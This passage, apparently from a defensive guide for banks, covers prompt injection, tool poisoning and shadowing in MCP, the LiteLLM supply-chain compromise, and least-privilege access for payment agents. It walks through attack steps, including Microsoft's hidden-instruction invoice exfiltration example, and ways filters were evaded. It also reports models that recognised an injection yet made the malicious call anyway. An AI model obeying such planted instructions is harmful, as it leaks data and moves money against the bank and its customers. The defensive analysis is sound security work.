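Attack success rates have fallen since the older studies. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in the browser test, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. Opus 5 also did better against 1,130 attacks that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes. TechFeed puts the attack success rate at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had dropped an earlier test because its attacks hardly ever worked on Claude models any more.

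The fall has been uneven, though. Mythos 5 was almost as easy to attack in the browser test as Opus 4.8, so a bank cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is safer. The type of work also matters. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed when it worked in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a screen. A low rate for coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent that reads suppliers' emails is safe. A bank that builds its own agent should also find out which of the developer's safeguards it will get, because the result of zero in 129 scenarios was for Anthropic's own product.

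Independent tests give a wider range. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually find it harder. But each attack had only one turn to work, while a real attacker could respond to what the agent did. Gray Swan has repeated the competition since, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the harms.

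*INFUSE* (2026), a test published in October, found a much higher average attack success rate, 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when judged by fixed rules. The tested agents had no added defences, and some used old or small models such as GPT-4o-mini. The average is therefore a poor guide to the best current models, but it is relevant to a bank that chooses a cheap one.

### What filters and training can do

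Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Input filters and model training are both probabilistic.

A filter examines text before the model acts on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it detects one, the application has to block the text or take some other action. In July 2026 Microsoft began adding a similar check to its email security service, which automatically quarantines messages it identifies with high confidence as attacks on AI assistants. Microsoft also uses Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognize it. The software puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between the words or converts all of it into a simple code. The model's standing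 instructions tell it not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it becomes more likely to ignore them. The drop from 31.5% to 3.70% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 occurred with no added safeguards, so it reflects changes in the model itself. Safeguards can lower the rate further. Anthropic reports that they cut it from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, whereas an earlier set had only brought it down to 7.6%.

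These measures stop many attacks, especially crude ones, but tests with a fixed list of attacks overstate how well they work. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but is still weak. A filter trained on known wording may catch every attack in a test but miss the same request in different words. Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier this way. Researchers therefore prefer adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack until something works. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

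The banking study shows that a defence can stop every attack on one set of tasks and be much less effective on a larger set, even when the attacks stay the same. One defence, which repeated the user's request after every tool call, stopped every attack on GPT-4o in the original 16 tasks but lost most of its effect when the researchers expanded the set to 48. A detector that scanned tool results stopped every attack in the first set and nearly every attack in the larger one, but it substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed in the larger set. At a bank, this would mean that the assistant failed to process some genuine invoices.

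Some developers now use adaptive tests. Anthropic's browser attacker tries and combines many techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. But it uses only techniques already known to work, so the results don't cover undiscovered methods.

The hardest message for the example assistant to filter would be a notice that a supplier has changed banks, because a fraudulent one need not contain hidden text or mention AI. Staff would have to handle every genuine change themselves if the filter blocked all such notices, and the bank would need some other way to check the new account if it let them through.

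### Why a low success rate may not be enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives the 63% from the earlier example of a model that refuses 99% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly describes a 1% rate reported by Anthropic as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

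| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The recent improvements are still worth having. Cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.2% lowers the chance of a breach in 100 attempts from 63% to 18%, and raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of a breach from 69 to 347. But an attacker could still make that many attempts, because emails cost almost nothing to send and a supplier mailbox has to accept messages from strangers.

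Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Given a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. (The measured 63% matches the earlier example only by coincidence.) For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

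One explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. The average is 1%, but the chance of success against a randomly chosen target after 100 attempts is

½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

The formula gives 63% because it treats every target as equally vulnerable. Resending the same message may also add little, since a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

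The formula is also too optimistic for the bank because attackers can reuse what works, as well as learn from failures. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. An attacker who can get the same model or commercial assistant can practise on a private copy and send the bank only the version that worked. The bank might then see a single email, which would make a limit on messages from each sender almost useless.

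A developer's published success rates for several attempts are a better guide than the formula if the test resembles the bank's own use. No published rate covers the example assistant's exact mix of invoices, tools and permissions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that it will happen and design their systems to contain it. A payment agent therefore needs both filters and controls that still work when the model follows an injected instruction.

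## Vet tools, connectors and suppliers

Hostile text can reach a bank's agent through its tools, even if the bank filters every email and web page the agent reads. The model reads a description of each tool, which the tool's operator writes. If a description contains an instruction, the model may follow that instruction without ever calling the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

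A poisoned tool description usually affects more sessions than a poisoned invoice, because hosts normally load the description whenever the tool is connected, while the invoice can influence the assistant only in sessions that read it.

### Microsoft's invoice example

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an agent much like the example assistant. A finance team builds the agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents, and connects it to a database of approved suppliers, email, and an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

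1. A developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description now has an instruction hidden in its formatting advice. The model is to fetch the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The agent picks up the new description automatically. Unless the team has set up a fresh approval for such changes, nobody looks at it.
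3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the outside server.
4. The server returns a believable "validated" result and passes the summary to the attacker. The analyst sees a normal answer.

The agent reads the data with the analyst's own permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. The agent then sends the data to a server the team has approved, and each action looks legitimate on its own.

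Microsoft reports that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but gives no figures and names no victims. The invoice case is illustrative, according to The Hacker News (2026). It is good evidence that the attack is possible but weak evidence of how common it is. Microsoft also sells several of the controls it recommends.

If the bank added a similar account-checking tool to the example assistant, the tool's developer would become a new entry point on the map. The tool needs only a supplier's account number, but a malicious tool description could direct the assistant to everything a hostile invoice can reach.

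### How often poisoned tools work

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) connected agents to two servers, a legitimate one that could handle files and web requests and a hostile one. They planted a secret in a file and gave each agent a harmless task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made the call the attacker wanted or contacted a server standing in for the attacker's.

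Researchers ran 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026, using 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and one setup with no framework. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the completed tests, but the rate depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
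| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Only some of the successful attacks verifiably sent the secret to the stand-in server. This happened in 255 tests, or 2.8% of those completed. The figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call without sending anything on.

None of the frameworks had deliberate protection, such as checking tool descriptions for instructions. In nine of the 12 setups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks relied on duplicate names.

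The newest Claude models did far better than older ones. In *MCPTox* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it still refused fewer than 3% of attacks. However, Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, and they caution that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A model can also refuse in words but still carry out the attack. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

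Attacks can be more effective when a malicious tool's description makes it seem like part of the job. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested such descriptions on browser tools. Agents called the malicious tool in 78% of tests with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. The average fell from 59% to 17% when the malicious tool did not share a name with another tool. Rejecting duplicate names is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't stop every attack.

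### How one tool can corrupt another

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so one description can change how it uses a different tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested this attack, known as tool shadowing, in three coding applications. When a user asked to send an email, a hostile description could make the model replace the intended recipient with another address. The application then sent the email without checking the address. The hostile tool never ran, so a log of its calls would not reveal the attack. In the example assistant, a shadowing attack might add a blind-copy address to every email to a supplier. *MCP-38* (2026) includes this blind-copy trick among its examples.

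Estimates of how often tools contaminate each other vary widely. Shadowing succeeded in 13.9% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, report 61.3% for attacks that spread from one MCP server to another, compared with 19.7% when they connected equivalent tools without MCP. They used models from 2024, which probably explains part of the difference from Shaikh and Montaruli's result. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports rates above 70%, but from only ten runs of each attack. Li and Liao (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, counted vulnerable tools instead of successful attempts, and found that 75% of 66 real tools were open to hijacking or data theft by another tool.

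Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of connected servers while keeping exactly one of them hostile.

| Servers connected | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

Newer models would probably give lower figures, but it makes sense that they rise as servers are added, because a hostile server then has more to misuse. Blocking all data flow between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. A payment agent has to compare invoices with orders and supplier records, so a bank cannot isolate every tool, but it can keep the number of outside tools small.

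### The LiteLLM compromise

An attacker who gets code into a software package does not need to influence the model. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) both confirm the attack.

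The LiteLLM breach seems to have started with Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses, which LiteLLM used when it built new versions. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal publishing credentials. On 24 March they uploaded two versions containing malware, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The malware searched each computer it ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

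LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the normal rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads equal about 46% of that total, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was latest.

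The number of victims is unknown. Download counts may overstate it because one firm's automated systems can download a package many times. Neither account gives the number of credentials the attackers obtained. LiteLLM found no sign of compromise in its previous 20 versions, and an outside security firm reviewed that result.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and the software it needs, was safe because it used versions fixed in advance. Some firms may have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server they used could install LiteLLM automatically. A filter on the model's input would not have stopped this attack or the Drift breach.

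### Seven checks, in order

1. Keep a register of approved tools, and block all others. Each entry should give the publisher, the exact package or server, the functions the agent may call and the data it may send. Microsoft advises switching off the setting that allows every tool on a server. The register catches tools that staff add themselves and fakes with nearly identical names. Staff can easily install something unsafe: Maloyan and Namiot looked at 127 installation guides, and 73% directed readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. The register misses an approved tool that later turns hostile, as in the Microsoft and LiteLLM cases. A listing in the public MCP registry is not a substitute for the bank's own review. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records there and found no tool definitions in any of them, because the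 registry's format does not include them.

2. Fix the version of every package. A lock file records the exact version of each package along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. This would have protected a bank that had already fixed an earlier LiteLLM version. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release, which gives others time to find malware. Urgent security fixes need a way round the wait. Fixed versions don't control what happens on a server that someone else runs. *ProbeID* (2026) followed tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days and found seven whose responses changed while the servers' version numbers stayed the same. Such changes can be innocent, since one of the seven tools reported current conditions.

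3. Review every changed description. When the bank approves a tool, its software should store h₀ = H(D₀), where D₀ is the full text of the tool's definition, including the descriptions of its arguments, and H is the hash function. At each later connection it calculates H(D) for the current text and blocks the tool if H(D) ≠ h₀. A person then reads the new text before approving it. This would have stopped Microsoft's example at the second step, provided the reviewer noticed the instruction. The bank may have to write this check itself, because none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested compares descriptions over time. The check misses a description that was hostile from the start, as well as hostile text in a tool's results. An automatic scanner is only a partial remedy. The researchers' own scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

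4. Require signed packages. A valid digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. PyPI offers a related check, called an attestation, which can reveal that a release did not come through the project's usual process. That could have exposed the LiteLLM uploads if the project had already been using it. Neither check shows that the code is safe. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed tool that kept confidential data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to an approved address. A security program from Meta blocked direct transfers to unapproved addresses in every trial, but the hidden data got through every time.

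5. Give each tool a named owner. This person approves changes, receives warnings from the supplier and removes the tool when the bank no longer needs it. A named owner catches problems that everyone assumes are someone else's job. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, and all five came back rejected. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host should review tool calls. The framework maker LangChain replied that its library should pass tool text on unchanged, and Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. An owner without the time or skill to check a tool misses just as much as no owner. In Microsoft's example, someone with authority had approved the server.

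6. Set contract terms on breach notice and data retention. The contract should give a deadline in hours for reporting a suspected breach, require a list of affected credentials and data, and apply the same terms to the supplier's own suppliers. Prompt notice limits how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but data may be gone within minutes. Retention limits reduce how much there is to steal. If the example assistant sends 200 invoices a day to an outside model, a provider that keeps them for 30 days holds 6,000 at any time, compared with 1,400 if it deletes them after seven. These terms don't prevent a breach, and a supplier cannot report one it hasn't noticed.

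7. Test the exit. The bank should disconnect the supplier for a day, revoke its credentials and check that staff or a replacement can still pay invoices. This catches forgotten connections and backup plans that don't work. Outside tools can also vanish: *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit of internet-facing MCP servers in which 41.6% disappeared within three days. A test may miss a change in security. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, replacing Claude Fable 5 with Amazon Nova Pro would raise the attack success rate from 0.4% to 49.7%, so the bank needs to repeat its security tests on the replacement model.

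Reviewing changed descriptions may not take much time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed MCP registry entries for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. The descriptions that live tools send to a model may change more often than these registry entries.

### When many firms share a supplier

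All seven checks look at one bank and its suppliers. They don't show how many other banks rely on the same companies.

Suppose 100 banks each face a 1% chance that their model supplier fails on a given day. If every bank has a different supplier and the failures are independent, an average of one bank is affected per day, and the chance that ten or more are affected on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share one supplier, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 lose service together. Each bank's risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that assessed only its own risk would not see the difference.

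An outage at a shared supplier can disrupt many customers at once, and a breach can expose them. A change that makes a popular model easier to attack would weaken every agent that uses it. Using several models does not necessarily help. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models from nine developers but reached all of them through LiteLLM and Amazon's cloud, so a failure of either could have cut off access to every model.

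The last of the FSB's 12 proposed practices covers outside AI suppliers. The FSB asks firms to consider supply-chain and concentration risks, suppliers' performance, transparency and data quality, and how the business would continue without those suppliers. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB describes them as a menu.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2025), Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues argue that a concentrated AI market and widespread use of similar models could worsen existing sources of systemic risk. Firms could end up with the same exposures and have no other provider to switch to if theirs failed. The report comes from the scientific advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It is expert advice and not a formal ESRB warning.

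Part of this argument has solid evidence. The Drift breach showed that one supplier's stolen credentials can endanger hundreds of organisations, and the LiteLLM compromise showed how quickly a malicious update can spread. Most firms in the Cambridge survey use outside companies' models, but the survey doesn't show how many depend on the same one. The claim that financial stability could be at risk if many firms lost an AI service is an inference. It depends on whether they use the service for essential work such as payments, and whether they can do that work without it.

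### What EU law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It makes several of the seven checks legal duties. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Before signing a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier. They must also have tested exit plans for these services.

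The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a bank's contracts with technology suppliers to cover where the supplier processes data, how the bank gets its data back and what help the supplier gives after an incident. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also accept audits and report developments that could seriously affect the service. DORA does not set a deadline in hours for a supplier to warn its customers of a breach, so a bank has to negotiate one. The bank remains responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it uses an outside supplier.

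DORA deals with concentration through separate rules for critical suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which suppliers are critical based on how much damage a failure would cause, which firms rely on the supplier and for what, and how easily those firms could replace it. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier does not cooperate with its investigations, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. It cannot force a supplier to adopt a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

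The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing language models. If a bank uses such a company's model through a listed cloud, DORA oversight covers the cloud supplier but may not cover the model's developer. The supplier rules are even less likely to cover free packages such as LiteLLM, because a bank that downloads one from PyPI usually has no service contract with its developers. The bank has to rely on its own checks of the code, starting with fixed versions.

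## Give the assistant only the access its task needs

Cutting the example assistant's access limits the damage from an attack, whether it starts with an invoice, a tool description or a stolen credential. Vetting suppliers makes a hostile tool less likely to get in, but in the first design a misled assistant can still read 800,000 customer records and write to the payment queue.

### The confused deputy

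Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how the computing company Tymshare lost its billing information. Customers sharing Tymshare's machines could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. One customer named that file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

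The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, even though the customer did not. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would not have been enough, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

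A supplier isn't allowed to add payments to the bank's queue, but the assistant is. If a supplier's invoice leads the assistant to queue a payment, the supplier has used the assistant's access. The same thing can happen without an attacker, as when a clerk whose own login doesn't open the customer database asks the assistant for a customer's details.

### Three ways to give an agent its rights

The easiest arrangement to maintain is a shared service account. The bank maintains one credential and one set of permissions, and the agent can work overnight with no user present. But anyone who can influence the agent can use all the account's permissions. Microsoft (2026) warns that sharing secrets between agents also destroys accountability and slows revocation. To cut off one agent, the bank would have to replace the credential for all of them.

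Alternatively, the agent can act with the rights of the person who asked. A clerk then can't use it to open anything the clerk couldn't open directly, and each system's existing rules still apply. But people usually have far more rights than one task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses its owner's broad GitHub token. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and a hostile instruction could make it use any of them in any repository the owner can access.

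The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and issues rights for each task. Let U be the set of actions the user may perform, A the set the bank allows this agent, and T the set this task needs. The agent should get only the actions in all three:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

For an overnight job with no user, U drops out. Limiting access to the task is the best choice for a payment agent, because neither the clerk nor the sender of an email can obtain more access than the task requires. It also takes the most work, since someone has to define the tasks and run the software that issues the rights. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its rights.

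A separate identity doesn't limit an assistant's access until the bank sets access rules. Microsoft warns that its identity service, Entra, allows every token request from an agent identity unless the customer sets an access policy that blocks unapproved requests. Compass Security also explains that an Entra "blueprint" holds the login credentials for all the agent identities created under it, so a thief who obtained those credentials might be able to use every identity.

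### One request, from sign-in to expiry

Microsoft's *Least privilege AI agents* (2026) describes a working template, built with the identity firm Curity, for an agent that reports on customers' share portfolios. Adapted to the example assistant, the process would run like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the bank's identity service and selects an invoice from supplier 2207. The host separately proves the assistant's identity.
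2. The host sends the clerk's token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. In the template, one exchange narrows the user's token, and another adds the agent's identity and the one MCP server that may accept the result. The final token lasts 15 minutes. Here it would name the clerk, the assistant, supplier 2207 and the permitted actions.
3. The model requests a tool call. Its text contains no token.
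4. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, compares the request with the token and the bank's fixed rules. It allows or refuses the call and records the decision.
5. If the engine allows the call, the host attaches the token and sends it. The receiving server checks the token again and returns only the records it covers.
6. The token expires. The next invoice needs a new one.

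The policy engine might make these decisions during the task:

| Requested action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier 2207's open invoices | Allow | The token covers it |
| Read supplier 3115's open invoices | Refuse | The token names a different supplier |
| Change supplier 2207's bank details | Refuse | The assistant may only read the supplier file |
| Draft a payment for the selected invoice | Allow | The token covers it |
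| Release the payment | Refuse | The assistant may only create drafts |

The engine has to check every call. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the old rule of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every attempt at access, not just the first. A hostile email may arrive after several harmless calls, so an early approval is little evidence that a later request is safe.

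Token expiry gives only limited protection. The intruder in the Drift breach copied Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes, well within a 15-minute limit. A short lifetime mainly stops a thief from using the token days later, and it doesn't prevent that if the thief also has a refresh token.

### Keep credentials away from the model

Anything in the model's input can end up in its output, including a password. The host should store credentials where the model can't read them and add them to a call only after the policy engine approves it. A prompt injection could still cause a permitted call, but it couldn't make the model reveal credentials for an attacker to use elsewhere.

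Credentials can still reach the model in two ways. Tool results and error messages sometimes contain them, so the host should remove them before adding the text to the model's input. MCP servers that run on the same machine normally get their credentials from program settings, which an agent may be able to read if it can run commands there. The example assistant doesn't need to run commands.

### MCP's authorisation rules

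Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, makes authorisation optional. A bank can therefore connect to a server that follows the protocol but never requires a token. A server that communicates over the web and supports authorisation should use OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard that Drift's connections used.

The strictest rules limit each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another system, so the server must obtain a separate one. Without this rule, a server that checks invoices could send a clerk's token to the ledger and act there with rights nobody meant to give it.

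The standard is looser about how much a token permits, and it only recommends short lifetimes. The server specifies which permissions, called scopes in OAuth, the client should request. If it specifies none for the task, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but whoever runs the server decides how long it is. The bank should set its own maximum on the authorisation server.

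### Limit rows and fields as well as systems

A permission such as "read the ledger" is too broad for the example assistant, which needs only a few of the 25 million entries. Row-level limits set which records a program can see, and field-level limits set which details of each record it can see.

The portfolio template uses row-level limits. Its token contains a customer number and a region, and the server adds both to every database query, so the model gets data only for that customer and region, whatever it requests. The example assistant would be limited by supplier number in the same way. Field-level limits could then leave out the contact details in the supplier file and return only the last four digits of the account number, which is enough to compare it with the one on an invoice.

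The supplier number must come from the clerk's selection or from ordinary software. If the model took it from an email, the sender could choose which supplier's records the model opens.

### The example assistant after the cuts

The bank now removes the assistant's access to the document store and the customer database, makes its access to the supplier file read-only, and limits its ledger access to open invoices. The assistant can create payment drafts but cannot change or release payments. If the bank receives 200 invoices a day and pays each after 30 days, about 200 × 30 = 6,000 invoices are open at any time.

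| Internal system | First design | After the cuts | Existing records still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Read | No access | None |
| Supplier file | Read and write | Read | 3,000 suppliers |
| Customer database | Read | No access | None |
| Ledger | Read | Read open invoices | 6,000 entries |
| Payment queue | Read and write | Create drafts | None |

An attacker using a hostile invoice can now reach three internal systems instead of five, and write to one instead of two. The assistant can no longer change suppliers' bank details, which also closes the path through the supplier file to the monthly payment run.

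If each token is also limited to one supplier, a single task can reach that supplier's record and, on average, 2 open invoices (6,000 ÷ 3,000). The larger figures still apply if an attacker breaches the server that enforces the limits, because that server can read everything the limits filter out.

The cuts create some work. The assistant can no longer check orders in the document store, so the bank's purchasing software has to add the order number and approved amount to each open invoice. Staff have to enter changes to suppliers' bank details themselves. The draft tool should accept only an invoice number and let the payment software take the account from the supplier file. If the tool accepted any account number, an attacker could put their own in an invoice. This is close to Hardy's solution, because the reference that identifies the payment also determines where the money can go.

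The assistant can still send email and search the web, so it could leak the few records it reads. Network controls are needed to restrict that traffic.

### Setting permissions automatically

The example assistant does one job, so the bank can set its permissions by hand. Setting permissions for a general-purpose agent is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can decide in advance what access it needs. An agent's needs depend on what the user later asks it to do, so software would have to predict them from the wording of each request.

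In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this approach with 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission had a risk weight from 1 to 3, for a total of 31. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions each one needed, then tested it on the other 100.

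| How the system set permissions | Weighted exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits for each department | 27.9% |
| Department limits and predictions from the task | 84.4% |

However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. At 200 tasks a day, staff would have to deal with about 46 such cases. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 32%. The 84.4% figure is also somewhat too high, because it counts wrongly removed permissions as exposure removed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that few of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, wrongly denied permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted more that the tasks didn't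 need.

Much of the remaining excess came from coarse permissions. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess by itself, which supports splitting such permissions according to how sensitive the data is.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These added nothing while the prediction model was working. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, so Noyan suggests applying the rules when an agent tries to use both. The finance department got no benefit. Its staff legitimately write to auditors and vendors, so Noyan had exempted it from the rule against combining database access with external email, which is one of the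 most important combinations for a supplier-payment agent.

The prediction model must also work only from trusted text. If part of a hostile invoice got into the task description, the model could grant the access the attacker wanted. Follow-up requests raise the same problem, because by then the agent may have read outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's input before predicting again is secure but loses the agent's earlier work.

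Another approach is to train the agent to use less of the access it has. Tu and Tu (2026) did this with a small model in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. In the training run they selected, the rate at which the model exceeded the authority a task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. But the training only makes misuse less likely, and they present it as a complement to enforced limits.

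### What JPMorgan Chase told the FSB

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB on 22 July 2026, also argues that systems should check which actions an agent may take, in what circumstances and on whose authority, as well as who may enter. The bank says each agent should have a clear owner and only the privileges its approved purpose needs. For riskier agents, it says firms should consider authorising each action just before it takes effect, since an agent's behaviour may not be fixed when developers build it. The bank also wants records that show who authorised an important action and how authority passed from one agent to another.

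JPMorgan Chase's response is good evidence of what a large bank considers sensible, but weaker evidence of what it has built. It describes a framework that the bank is still building to support more advanced agents later. The bank acknowledges that many of these practices are at an early stage and that firms don't yet apply them uniformly. It also has an interest in flexible rules, and asks the FSB not to require the same controls for every agent. Some of its plans depend on outside suppliers, which may not give a bank enough information to check an agent's actions.

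### How narrow access can still fail

Permissions tend to accumulate. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add write access without redesigning the role. Temporary access also becomes permanent when it has no expiry date. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that the accounts it analysed across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

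MCP can produce the same result within a single session. When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the client should request the missing scopes together with all those it requested before. If Sₙ is the set requested so far and Cₙ is the set the server now demands, the next request is

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Cₙ

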